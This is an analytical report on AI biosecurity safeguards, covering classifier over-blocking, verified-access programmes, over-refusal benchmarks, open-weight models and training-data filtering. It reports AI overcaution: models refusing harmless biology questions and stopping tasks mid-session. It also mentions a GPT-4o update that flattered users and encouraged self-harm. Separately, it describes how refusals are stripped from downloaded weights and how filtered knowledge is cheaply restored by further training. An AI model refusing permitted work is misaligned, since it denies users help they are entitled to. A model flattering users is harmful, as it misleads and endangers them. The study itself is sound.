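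Many users were unhappy. Anthropic had promoted the model's abilities in drug discovery, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that it would reroute questions about biology and chemistry. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that users complained of harmless requests setting off the safeguards and of sessions that stopped in the middle of a task. The over-blocking became a running joke. One observer said the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". (Access to Fable 5 also stopped altogether for a time from 12 June, but ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* attributes this to a government order about cybersecurity.)

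Anthropic replied that it had known the launch would frustrate biologists, but that the alternative was to keep the model from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. This is a fair defence of the launch, because programmers and lawyers got a better model sooner and biologists could still use the model they had used the week before. It is a weaker defence of how long the restrictions lasted, because a scientist whose competitors work in another field, or with another company's model, loses something by waiting.

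On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier. The company had trained the original on a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution, about what to allow and what to block. Staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier and tested it. The new version still blocks some requests that resemble dangerous ones but are very probably harmless, though this safety margin is smaller than before.

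In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related diversions by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 to explain a blood test or help with biology homework, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecule design stayed blocked. Anthropic said the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

The 85% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of biology requests the system diverted before. If it had been diverting 90%, it would now divert 13.5%, or about one in seven. Anthropic also doesn't report how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. It says only that it checked that the classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The update helped ordinary users a great deal, but the published information doesn't show whether it also lets more dangerous requests through.

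Such a large cut within two months suggests that the launch version was far from the best available trade-off. Some of the improvement came from a classifier that better distinguished harmless requests from dangerous ones, which doesn't require accepting more misses. Anthropic could presumably have done more of this work before launch, though it would have had less real use to learn from.

It is also unclear how much safety the diversions provided. Opus 5 has its own safeguards and less biological ability than Fable 5, but it drafted a complete grant application in one of the misuse cases Anthropic disclosed in September. Diversion limits the help a user gets, but a trained scientist may still get substantial help.

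### Verified access for researchers

Without information about who is asking, a classifier at any setting will treat the same question from a vaccine laboratory and an attacker identically. Verified access is meant to solve this problem by checking people and institutions first, then relaxing the safeguards for those who pass.

| Programme | Who can apply | What approval gives | What remains restricted |
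|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology | The models still have safeguards, and Fable is not among the models listed |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a biology purpose that fits their mission | OpenAI's general models for approved biological work | Work outside the approved application, and OpenAI's most capable biology models |
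| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind programme | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement, and laboratories at US universities | A model built for the life sciences | Use by anyone the organisation hasn't had approved |

Anthropic developed its programme after the Fable 5 launch. From June, selected biology researchers could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions. On 27 August, Anthropic said that other biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to its Opus models. It said it was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for the life sciences, and it had just enrolled the first participants. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life science researchers could apply for that model's advanced capabilities through the verification programme.

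OpenAI offers access by more than one route. Its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a specialised model in April, at first only for business customers in the United States. Since 11 September, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply. They must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules and staff to prevent misuse, and limit access to approved users in secure systems. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate plan for academic laboratories, open only to universities in the United States. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* introduces another programme for vetted developers and government partners who work on defences against outbreaks.

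OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out what an organisation must promise for trusted access to OpenAI's general models. Applicants must prove their identity and their authority to apply. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health and supervised teaching. OpenAI asks organisations about their channels for reporting misconduct, their controls on insiders and whether a named person monitors how staff use the programme. Organisations must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end their access at any time without a refund.

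OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lets vetted customers get more detail on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with making weapons. In the same document, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

These programmes make sense because the people who most need a model's biological abilities are often the easiest to verify. A pharmaceutical company has a registered address, a safety committee and a public record of its research. Verification reduces the risk of misuse but shifts some of it to stolen accounts and insiders. An approved account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one, and an employee with bad intentions benefits from the employer's reputation. OpenAI's rules on insiders and Anthropic's monitoring for leaked credentials address these dangers, but they do little about a state laboratory with a plausible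 medical purpose, as in most of the cases Anthropic has disclosed. A developer can refuse applicants from certain countries, but that also excludes ordinary scientists there.

The requirements also favour large organisations. A small university laboratory outside the United States doesn't qualify for OpenAI's academic plan and may not have a business agreement or a person to monitor insiders. An independent researcher is even less likely to meet the requirements. Anthropic has left some room for smaller groups by telling applicants for its rare-disease grants that projects which trigger its biology classifiers may get exemptions, but an exemption for grant-holders isn't a general route for small laboratories. The effect on small laboratories is easy to overlook because companies' figures don't include scientists who are discouraged from applying.

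### What BioTIER measures

Developers' own numbers come from tests that outsiders can't repeat. SecureBio's benchmark, BioTIER, puts the same questions to many companies' models and measures both kinds of mistake. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe its 542 prompts, which 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. They fall into three tiers:

- 249 prompts on a narrow range of subjects that could contribute to a catastrophe. SecureBio thinks models should refuse these for all ordinary users.
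- 149 prompts on dual-use research, which models should answer for verified researchers but refuse for everyone else.
- 144 prompts on related biology, which models should always answer. Some are ordinary science, and others are harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

The "refuse" score is the share of prompts in the first two tiers that a model correctly declines, and the "permit" score is the share in the third tier that it correctly answers. The team tested 52 models from ten developers and asked each question ten times. Three AI models voted on whether each reply provided what the user wanted.

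Refuse scores ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest. Most of the larger Claude models scored above 90%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 models and xAI's Grok models were mostly in the middle. Newer models usually scored higher than older ones. Google's Gemini models, for example, rose from around 10% to about 50% between two generations. Anthropic's smaller and older models scored much lower than its flagships, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 41.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 28.1%. This is consistent with a policy of putting the strongest safeguards on the most capable models.

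Most models also answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were the Claude models with the highest refuse scores. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Their mistaken refusals clustered in questions close to the boundary with harmful ones, so the scores don't imply that these models would refuse about a quarter of ordinary biology questions. But Anthropic's models were also more likely than others to decline conceptual questions, while other models mainly declined practical ones. This is a problem for teachers and students, because most of their questions are conceptual.

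One result suggests that the layers of safeguards may not be independent. A single subject, which SecureBio doesn't name, accounted for more than 40% of the prompts that the four strictest models answered but should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. If several companies overlook the same subject, a user who switches between their models won't face a new obstacle. Developers may instead have considered the subject and judged it less dangerous than SecureBio did.

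### How refusals change after release

A system card describes a model's safeguards at about the time of release, but the company can change those safeguards a week later without changing the model. SecureBio noticed this when it repeated its tests on four models in July 2026. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports results from regular testing since early October.

| Model | Period in 2026 | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
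|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | Almost unchanged |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | Almost unchanged |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | Steady at about 99% | 37.3% → 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% → about 80% | Slightly up, to 97–99% |

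Gemini's improvement came almost entirely from blocks outside the model, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a classifier. Gemini refused many more dangerous prompts without refusing noticeably more harmless ones. This is the best evidence in the table that a developer can improve safety without making a model less useful, at least when its safeguards start out weak.

Opus 5.5 was adjusted in the opposite direction. Anthropic had given it safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, and in late October it refused more than 60% of the harmless prompts. This is consistent with its refusal in September to answer Constantinides and Quick's question about an ordinary laboratory method. A week after the October test, it answered over half of the harmless prompts and still refused about 99% of the dangerous ones, so the extra refusals in October had not measurably improved safety on these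 prompts.

Safeguards may provide some protection that BioTIER can't measure. Its prompts are single, direct questions, with no follow-up attempts to get past a refusal. A classifier with a wide margin might hold up better against someone who keeps trying. The scores also don't show how useful an answer would be to an attacker, because a vague but substantive answer counts the same as a detailed one.

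### Why a high refusal rate can mislead

A model that refused everything would get a perfect refuse score, so the two scores have to be read together. One way to combine them is Youden's *J*, their sum minus one, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that refuses at random. SecureBio's latest figures give a *J* of about 0.56 for Opus 5.5 and about 0.78 for Grok 4.7, although Opus 5.5 refuses far more of the dangerous prompts.

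In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and Brkić (2026) applied this statistic to a different set of 141 prompts, which they wrote in groups of three that differed only in how risky the biology was. The 19 models they tested refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same prompts. Grok 4.20 distinguished the risk levels best, with a *J* of 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's *J* was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and the model was no better at detecting dual-use requests. Nine of 18 models sometimes gave a warning and then helped anyway, which a count of refusals doesn't capture.

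These results support the researchers who say that some of Anthropic's blocking has been clumsy. They don't show that Grok has the better safeguards, because *J* counts missing a dangerous prompt and refusing a harmless one as equally bad. Opus 5.5 misses about 1% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts and declines about 43% of the harmless ones, while Grok 4.7 misses about 20% and declines about 2%. With equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests, Opus 5.5 would be the better choice if a miss did at least 2.2 times as much harm as a needless refusal, and almost everyone would agree that it does.

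Real users ask far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. If one request in 100,000 were dangerous, as in the earlier example, answering a dangerous request would have to be about 217,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one to justify the extra refusals. That is possible when the worst outcome is an epidemic, but it is no longer obvious. The true figure should be lower, because most harmless requests resemble dangerous ones much less than BioTIER's do, so fewer would be refused. A company can't work out the right setting from benchmark scores without also knowing what its users ask.

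Both benchmarks consist of questions and answers, but more and more biologists give whole projects to AI agents. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) attempts to test this kind of work. Of its 107 tasks, 61 are routine research and 46 contain a hidden hazard, so an agent has to notice the hazards without abandoning ordinary work. An agent that stops halfway through a long analysis can waste more of a scientist's time than a chatbot that declines one question.

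### Data that would show whether the balance is right

Developers could fairly easily measure false positives, the harmless requests that their classifiers block. They could publish how many biology requests they block, by type of user and subject, and let outside biologists judge a random sample of them. A sample of a thousand would be enough to estimate closely what share were harmless.

The same sample would reveal almost nothing about the dangerous requests that safeguards miss. At the middle setting in the invented example, a thousand blocked requests would probably include no dangerous ones, and the two that got through would be hidden among nearly ten million others. To estimate how many dangerous requests get through, developers need people who try to defeat the safeguards. Their results would be most useful if they covered biology and the exact version that the public uses, and if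 the developer reported how many people tried, how many succeeded and how long they took. Outsiders should repeat the tests whenever a company substantially changes a classifier, as SecureBio now does with its simpler prompts.

The companies could publish how many people apply for verified access, how many they reject, how long applicants wait, and how these figures vary by country and institution size. They should also report how often approved users break the rules. If approved users almost never break them, and small laboratories make up most of the rejections, the requirements are probably too strict.

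Measuring how much useful research the safeguards prevent would be harder. Since companies admit researchers to these programmes gradually, they could admit equally qualified applicants in random order and, after six months, compare the progress of those admitted with that of those still waiting. A small difference would mean that scientists lose little by using weaker models. If the difference were large, companies would have a strong reason to speed up their checks.

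Anthropic could have used its August update to collect the most important evidence by having equally skilled testers attack the old and new classifiers for the same number of hours. If both had held up equally well, the extra questions blocked by the old classifier would have added no protection. If testers had broken the new one in a tenth of the time, biologists would at least have known that their inconvenience had made misuse harder.

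## Do safeguards matter when open-weight models can be downloaded?

The classifiers, account checks and bans that protect a hosted model have no effect on someone who downloads a different model and runs it privately. In 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by roughly four to ten months, depending on the measure. Safeguards on hosted models therefore mainly restrict access to abilities that downloadable models don't have yet. Whether this justifies the inconvenience to biologists depends on how far open-weight models trail in biology, and on what defences the world can build before they catch up.

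### What a download leaves behind

A developer can publish a classifier along with the weights, but users then decide whether to run it, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out. No company sees the requests, so nobody can review the traffic or ban an account. Trained refusals come with the weights, but users can remove them, and people have already done this to thousands of text models.

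Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show why releasing open weights is irreversible. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. If someone found an equally serious flaw in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, the company could publish a better version but could not withdraw the old one. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

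Researchers can't easily find out how people use downloaded models, so a lack of reported biological misuse of open models is very weak evidence that none has occurred.

### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. The difference in index scores was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's collection of findings, also includes an earlier estimate of the gap and one for cybersecurity.

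Other measurements give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a larger gap on those whose questions are private. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured cybersecurity skills, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Measurement | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
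| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because a model may have seen public questions during training. If they are, the usual estimate that open models trail the frontier by about four months understates the gap.

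There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set, so SaferAI did not have to remove any safeguards to get the model to attempt them.

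An open-weight model can also be a concern without matching the best hosted model. SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0% on its virology test in April 2026, but o3 had already scored well above the average specialist a year earlier. An open-weight model could therefore be a year behind the best models and still outscore most virologists on a written test.

If the gap in biology is also four to ten months, open-weight models reached the level of Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 protections, between September 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader restrictions in June 2026, and open-weight models would reach its level between October 2026 and April 2027. On this rough estimate, open-weight models now have the abilities covered by the 2025 protections, but the restrictions added in 2026 may still cover some abilities that no open-weight model has.

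### What the developers disclose about biology

Some developers of open-weight models publish their own assessments of biological risk. The American company Reflection AI published one in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released in November with Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection AI rates Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning that, compared with similar open-weight models, it does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or materially expand the threats.

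Like NTIA's, this test measures marginal risk, so it would miss an increase that built up over many small steps. Reflection AI also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests of all kinds and helps with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures apply to ordinary users of the model as released, but not to someone who has altered it.

Meta and OpenAI have both cited SecureBio's biology tests in their safety documents. Mueller and Donoughe list five developers that have done so for major releases, none of them Chinese.

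DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, three of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, were not among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks METR counted in December 2025. Some of the most useful public evidence about their models' biological abilities comes from outsiders, including OpenAI, which tested models from all three in 2025. Outside tests can measure a model's abilities, but they can't show what the developer knew before release or what result would have made it keep the weights private.

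Z.AI has disclosed more about its process, including the staged release of GLM-5.3. But outsiders also need to know what the evaluations found, as SaferAI's result for the previous version shows.

### OpenAI's worst-case assessment of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI asked how dangerous someone with technical expertise and a large budget could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made a copy of the model as capable in biology as they could, then compared it with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

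The altered model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five percentage points better than DeepSeek's model. OpenAI had judged o3 below its High threshold. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available to the public but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

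The comparison with other open models was probably cautious. Wallace and colleagues hadn't tried to make those models as capable as possible, so they may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because o3 had come out only about four months earlier and OpenAI had already begun to treat a newer model, ChatGPT agent, as High. The assessment suggests that an open-weight model could approach the biological abilities of a recent hosted model within months, though neither was at the frontier by then.

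Wallace and colleagues recognised that a series of small increases could add up to the High or Critical level, and recommended that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They also thought that even small open models might eventually reach High, and called for more investment in society's resilience to biological threats. OpenAI's assessment therefore supports releasing gpt-oss, but also the view that the same reasoning can't justify every later release.

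### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning dangerous material by removing documents from its training data. This safeguard remains in place when people download the weights, because the weights don't contain the knowledge. A model that has learned the material and been trained not to share it may still reveal it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known test of the idea, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter used a list of key terms to find documents that might contain dangerous biology. In one version, a classifier then reviewed some of those documents and kept the harmless ones. The stricter version, without the classifier, removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took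 less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with biology questions from WMDP. On a version designed to make guessing harder, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, although methods applied after training lowered those scores further. The filtered models were no worse in unrelated areas such as common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

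The main advantage of filtering was that it made the missing knowledge harder for the researchers to restore. The filtered models withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had.

The findings are limited because the models were small and well below the frontier, and the questions were only a proxy for dangerous ability. The filter also removed harmless documents, and their removal might have had effects that standard tests missed. A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can already find the information needs the model less.

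O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the data may be harder. The WMDP questions and data cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they were designed to be fairly harmless. So filtering may stop someone who lacks expertise but do little against a well-funded team that has it, which is almost the reverse of what the novel weapons thresholds require.

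### What later studies found about filtering

Later work has mostly confirmed that filtering can remove knowledge selectively. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Filtering became more effective as the models grew.

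In medicine, Rathi and Radford found that filtered models learned to refuse more readily than unfiltered ones. Some researchers had worried that filtering would have the opposite effect, because a model might need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. It is still unknown whether the finding holds for dangerous biology in a much larger model.

A developer can go further than filtering by actively suppressing chosen knowledge while a model learns everything else. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this with medical knowledge in *DETER*. Restoring that knowledge to a one-billion-parameter model took more than twenty times as much further training as it did after filtering alone. This is promising, but nobody has shown that the method works on a model the size of Beam, which has 501 billion parameters.

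OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data it used to train gpt-oss, but the model still performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn enough from the data that remains. But it does mean that a developer's statement that it "filtered" biological data is of little use without details. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned such filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much of it they removed, or how well the filtering worked.

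Classifiers also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the target material, but only 44% of what it removed was on target. The filter discarded over 8% of the training data, so the model never saw harmless text that made up more than 4% of the data, probably including some useful biology. A researcher who downloads the model can't apply for an exemption, as a user of a hosted model can, because the model never learned the removed material.

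Some researchers are trying to avoid this trade-off by confining dangerous knowledge to one part of a model during training. The developer could delete that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for verified researchers. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, this approach worked in earlier experiments even when the developer had identified only half of the harmful examples, too few for an ordinary filter to work.

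Some developers already filter their training data. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio has supplied lists of dangerous topics and training datasets that were used directly in designing several leading models. But Reflection AI says that it filtered Beam's data for things such as sexual content and personal information, and that it will add filters for specific harms in future. Reflection AI therefore released Beam without filtering out dangerous biological data, the biological safeguard most likely to remain in place after a model is downloaded.

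### Biological models and the data behind them

Most specialised biological models are open-weight, so filtering training data matters even more for them than for chatbots. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. As intended, this made it much worse at predicting the effects of changes to viral proteins but little worse at other tasks.

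These exclusions may not last. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that others may be able to recover the missing abilities of models such as Evo 2, and that some of the relevant information remained in the model despite the filtering.

Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI and SecureBio, tested this more systematically by training protein models of five sizes with and without viral data. Removing viral data made the models worse at predicting features of viral proteins but left their other abilities mostly intact. Increasing model size improved the filtered models only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on one viral task, but 99% as much on the same task with other proteins. However, further training restored the lost performance in even the largest models for about $80 of computing time.

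This result is more worrying than the one for language models, because the relevant data are mostly public and a person wouldn't need to pay experts to write them. The study is limited because Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, used one family of models, and measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm. But the cost would have to rise a thousandfold before it deterred a serious team. The researchers conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

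In early 2026, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities proposed in *Science* that access to the most sensitive biological data should depend on how dangerous the data would be in an AI model. Bettelheim and Owens write that the researchers were most worried about data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. The researchers also criticised developers for releasing biological models without basic safety assessments, a practice they said other parts of the life sciences wouldn't tolerate.

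Maiwald and colleagues' results give some support to narrow controls of this kind. In one of their larger models, filtering reduced performance mostly on the virus families whose data they had removed. Training on other kinds of data didn't easily make up for the missing data, so a government might be able to restrict a small amount of data without making models worse at biology in general.

Controls on data face serious objections, however. They can't recall data that are already public, so they would be most useful for unpublished results. But other scientists most need those results during an outbreak, when a delay of weeks could slow the development of tests and vaccines. Researchers in poorer countries might wait longest for approval, even if the samples came from their own patients. If only one country restricted its databases, both honest and dishonest users would turn to another's.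 A workable scheme would need emergency access, quick decisions and a narrow definition of sensitive data. Even then, it would be easier to justify for a new dataset than for an old one.

### Futile, or a way to buy time?

Some people conclude from these facts that restricting hosted models is futile, because an attacker can use a downloaded model instead. Others conclude that the restrictions are useful because they delay public access to dangerous abilities by several months.

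The argument that safeguards are futile is strongest where open models already give good answers. When a hosted model refuses a question that open models answer, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Constantinides and Quick's test, the refusal inconveniences a biologist but barely slows an attacker. Restrictions may also push people towards unmonitored models, so a company that blocks a suspicious user may lose the chance to find out what they are doing.

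But the argument assumes that people will switch to open models, and the five cases Anthropic disclosed suggest that many don't. Those scientists could have used free models, yet they went to the trouble of using Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, perhaps because they wanted its greater ability or found it more convenient. This evidence is one-sided, since Anthropic can't see anyone who chose an open model, but it shows that a safeguard on a hosted model can affect real users even when alternatives exist.

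The value of a delay depends on how dangerous the new ability is. Suppose unrestricted access to an ability would create a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic, and open models gain the ability six months after hosted ones. Perfect safeguards on every hosted model would then reduce the risk by about half a percentage point, which is worth $50 billion using the invented $10 trillion loss from earlier. If the yearly chance were 0.01%, the same delay would be worth $500 million. Safeguards that stopped only half of the misuse would be worth half as much.

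The delay recurs with each generation of models, because each brings new abilities. If hosted safeguards hold and open-weight models stay six months behind, the public always gets unrestricted access to new abilities six months late. This benefit disappears if open-weight models catch up, or if one leading developer releases a hosted model with weak safeguards.

A delay is worth more if a defence is ready by the end of it. Most biological defences take much longer to build than the gap lasts, so a delay of several months mostly helps those already under way. The latest American DNA screening rules, for example, will have taken around three to seven times as long as the gap to come into full effect. The Decoder reports that AISI has a similar concern about cybersecurity, where a shorter gap gives defenders less time to prepare.

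Tests of hosted models also show what open models will soon be able to do, whether or not developers restrict the hosted ones. So even someone who thinks the restrictions are futile has good reason to want thorough testing before release, and to want governments to act on the results.

Restrictions are easiest to defend for abilities that no open model has, such as the expert-level help that Anthropic worries its Mythos models could give, and hardest to defend for questions that several open models answer well. A developer could review its classifiers whenever a strong open model appears, and relax the rules on subjects where the hosted model no longer adds much. But every developer might then use its rivals as an excuse to weaken its safeguards, which Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to prevent. An independent body could reduce that risk by deciding when the rules on a subject can be relaxed.

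### Measurements that would decide between them

The most useful measurement would be the gap between the best hosted and open-weight models in biology specifically. An independent tester could give both the same private biology tasks every few months, with safeguards off. The tester should use the strongest version of each open model that a capable team could produce, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because an attacker could modify the released model.

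A laboratory trial that included one group using hosted models and another using open-weight models would be much better evidence than test scores, which wouldn't settle the matter alone. If both groups did equally well, and clearly better than people with only the internet, restricting the hosted models would protect very little. If the hosted group did twice as well as the open-weight group, the restrictions would protect a valuable lead. If neither group did better than people with only the internet, there would be little reason to restrict either kind of model for that task.

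It would also help to know how many people switch to an open model after a refusal. Developers could ask biologists whose harmless requests were blocked whether they then used an open model, gave up, or found the answer elsewhere. Attackers may behave differently, but if almost every biologist got the answer from another model within ten minutes, a determined attacker would be unlikely to give up.

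Filtering still needs a large experiment. A developer could train two versions of a model near the open-weight frontier, one with dangerous biology in its training data and one without, then pay independent teams to try to restore the missing knowledge to the filtered version. The developer should publish what the teams spent, how long they took and how much useful biology the filtered model had lost. If restoring the knowledge cost $100, filtering would add little for a model of that size, but if it cost several million dollars and filtering had left ordinary biology intact, that would be a strong argument for requiring filtering before release.

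Finally, governments could publish how long each major defence, such as wider DNA screening or faster vaccine production, still needs, alongside how far open models currently lag behind hosted ones. A six-month delay would be valuable if a defence were due in five months. If every important defence were still three years away and nobody was speeding them up, hosted safeguards would only postpone the danger.

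## Do developers keep their commitments?

Safeguards on a hosted model give temporary protection only if the developer runs them. In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly applied stronger safeguards when their frameworks called for them, and sometimes earlier. But Anthropic has also withdrawn its broadest promise and rewritten a biological threshold weeks before releasing a model that may have crossed the old one. It then found that about 50,000 contractors had been able to use its models without classifiers for eleven months. The public knows this because Anthropic published it, so its long list of failures doesn't show that it has the worst record.

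### The promise Anthropic withdrew in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The next version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), drops that commitment, which it describes as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

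The main reason was the collective-action argument described earlier, that a company pausing alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. Another reason came from Anthropic's experience with biology. The company had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act as well. Instead, it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity", where the evidence of danger was too uncertain to easily convince a government. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.

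As GovAI points out, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could force the company into an expensive upgrade or a pause. That incentive would have been strongest for new biological weapons, where the decision depends heavily on judgement.

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the company's safety policy, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding.

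Anthropic's promise always had an exception, stated in a footnote, which the company widened over time. GovAI's history of the clause shows that in 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic's own 2026 summary of the promise leaves out the exception.

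The public record suggests that Anthropic withdrew the promise before it became difficult to keep. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections in 2025, as the old policy required, though it later learned that they didn't cover all of its traffic. It kept them after rewriting the policy. The rewrite would make a difference at a higher threshold. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals' safeguards lagged behind. It now starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

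GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they argue that it could have committed to more unilaterally, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's first policy will weaken their commitments too, without adopting the new reporting that Anthropic added. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework, announced in August 2026, will be an early test of that.

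### Permission to match a careless rival

OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards, but only under strict conditions, including a public announcement. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is looser. It presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says Google's own adoption may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

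Developers could plausibly argue that the condition for relaxing their biological safeguards already holds, because anyone can download GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks.

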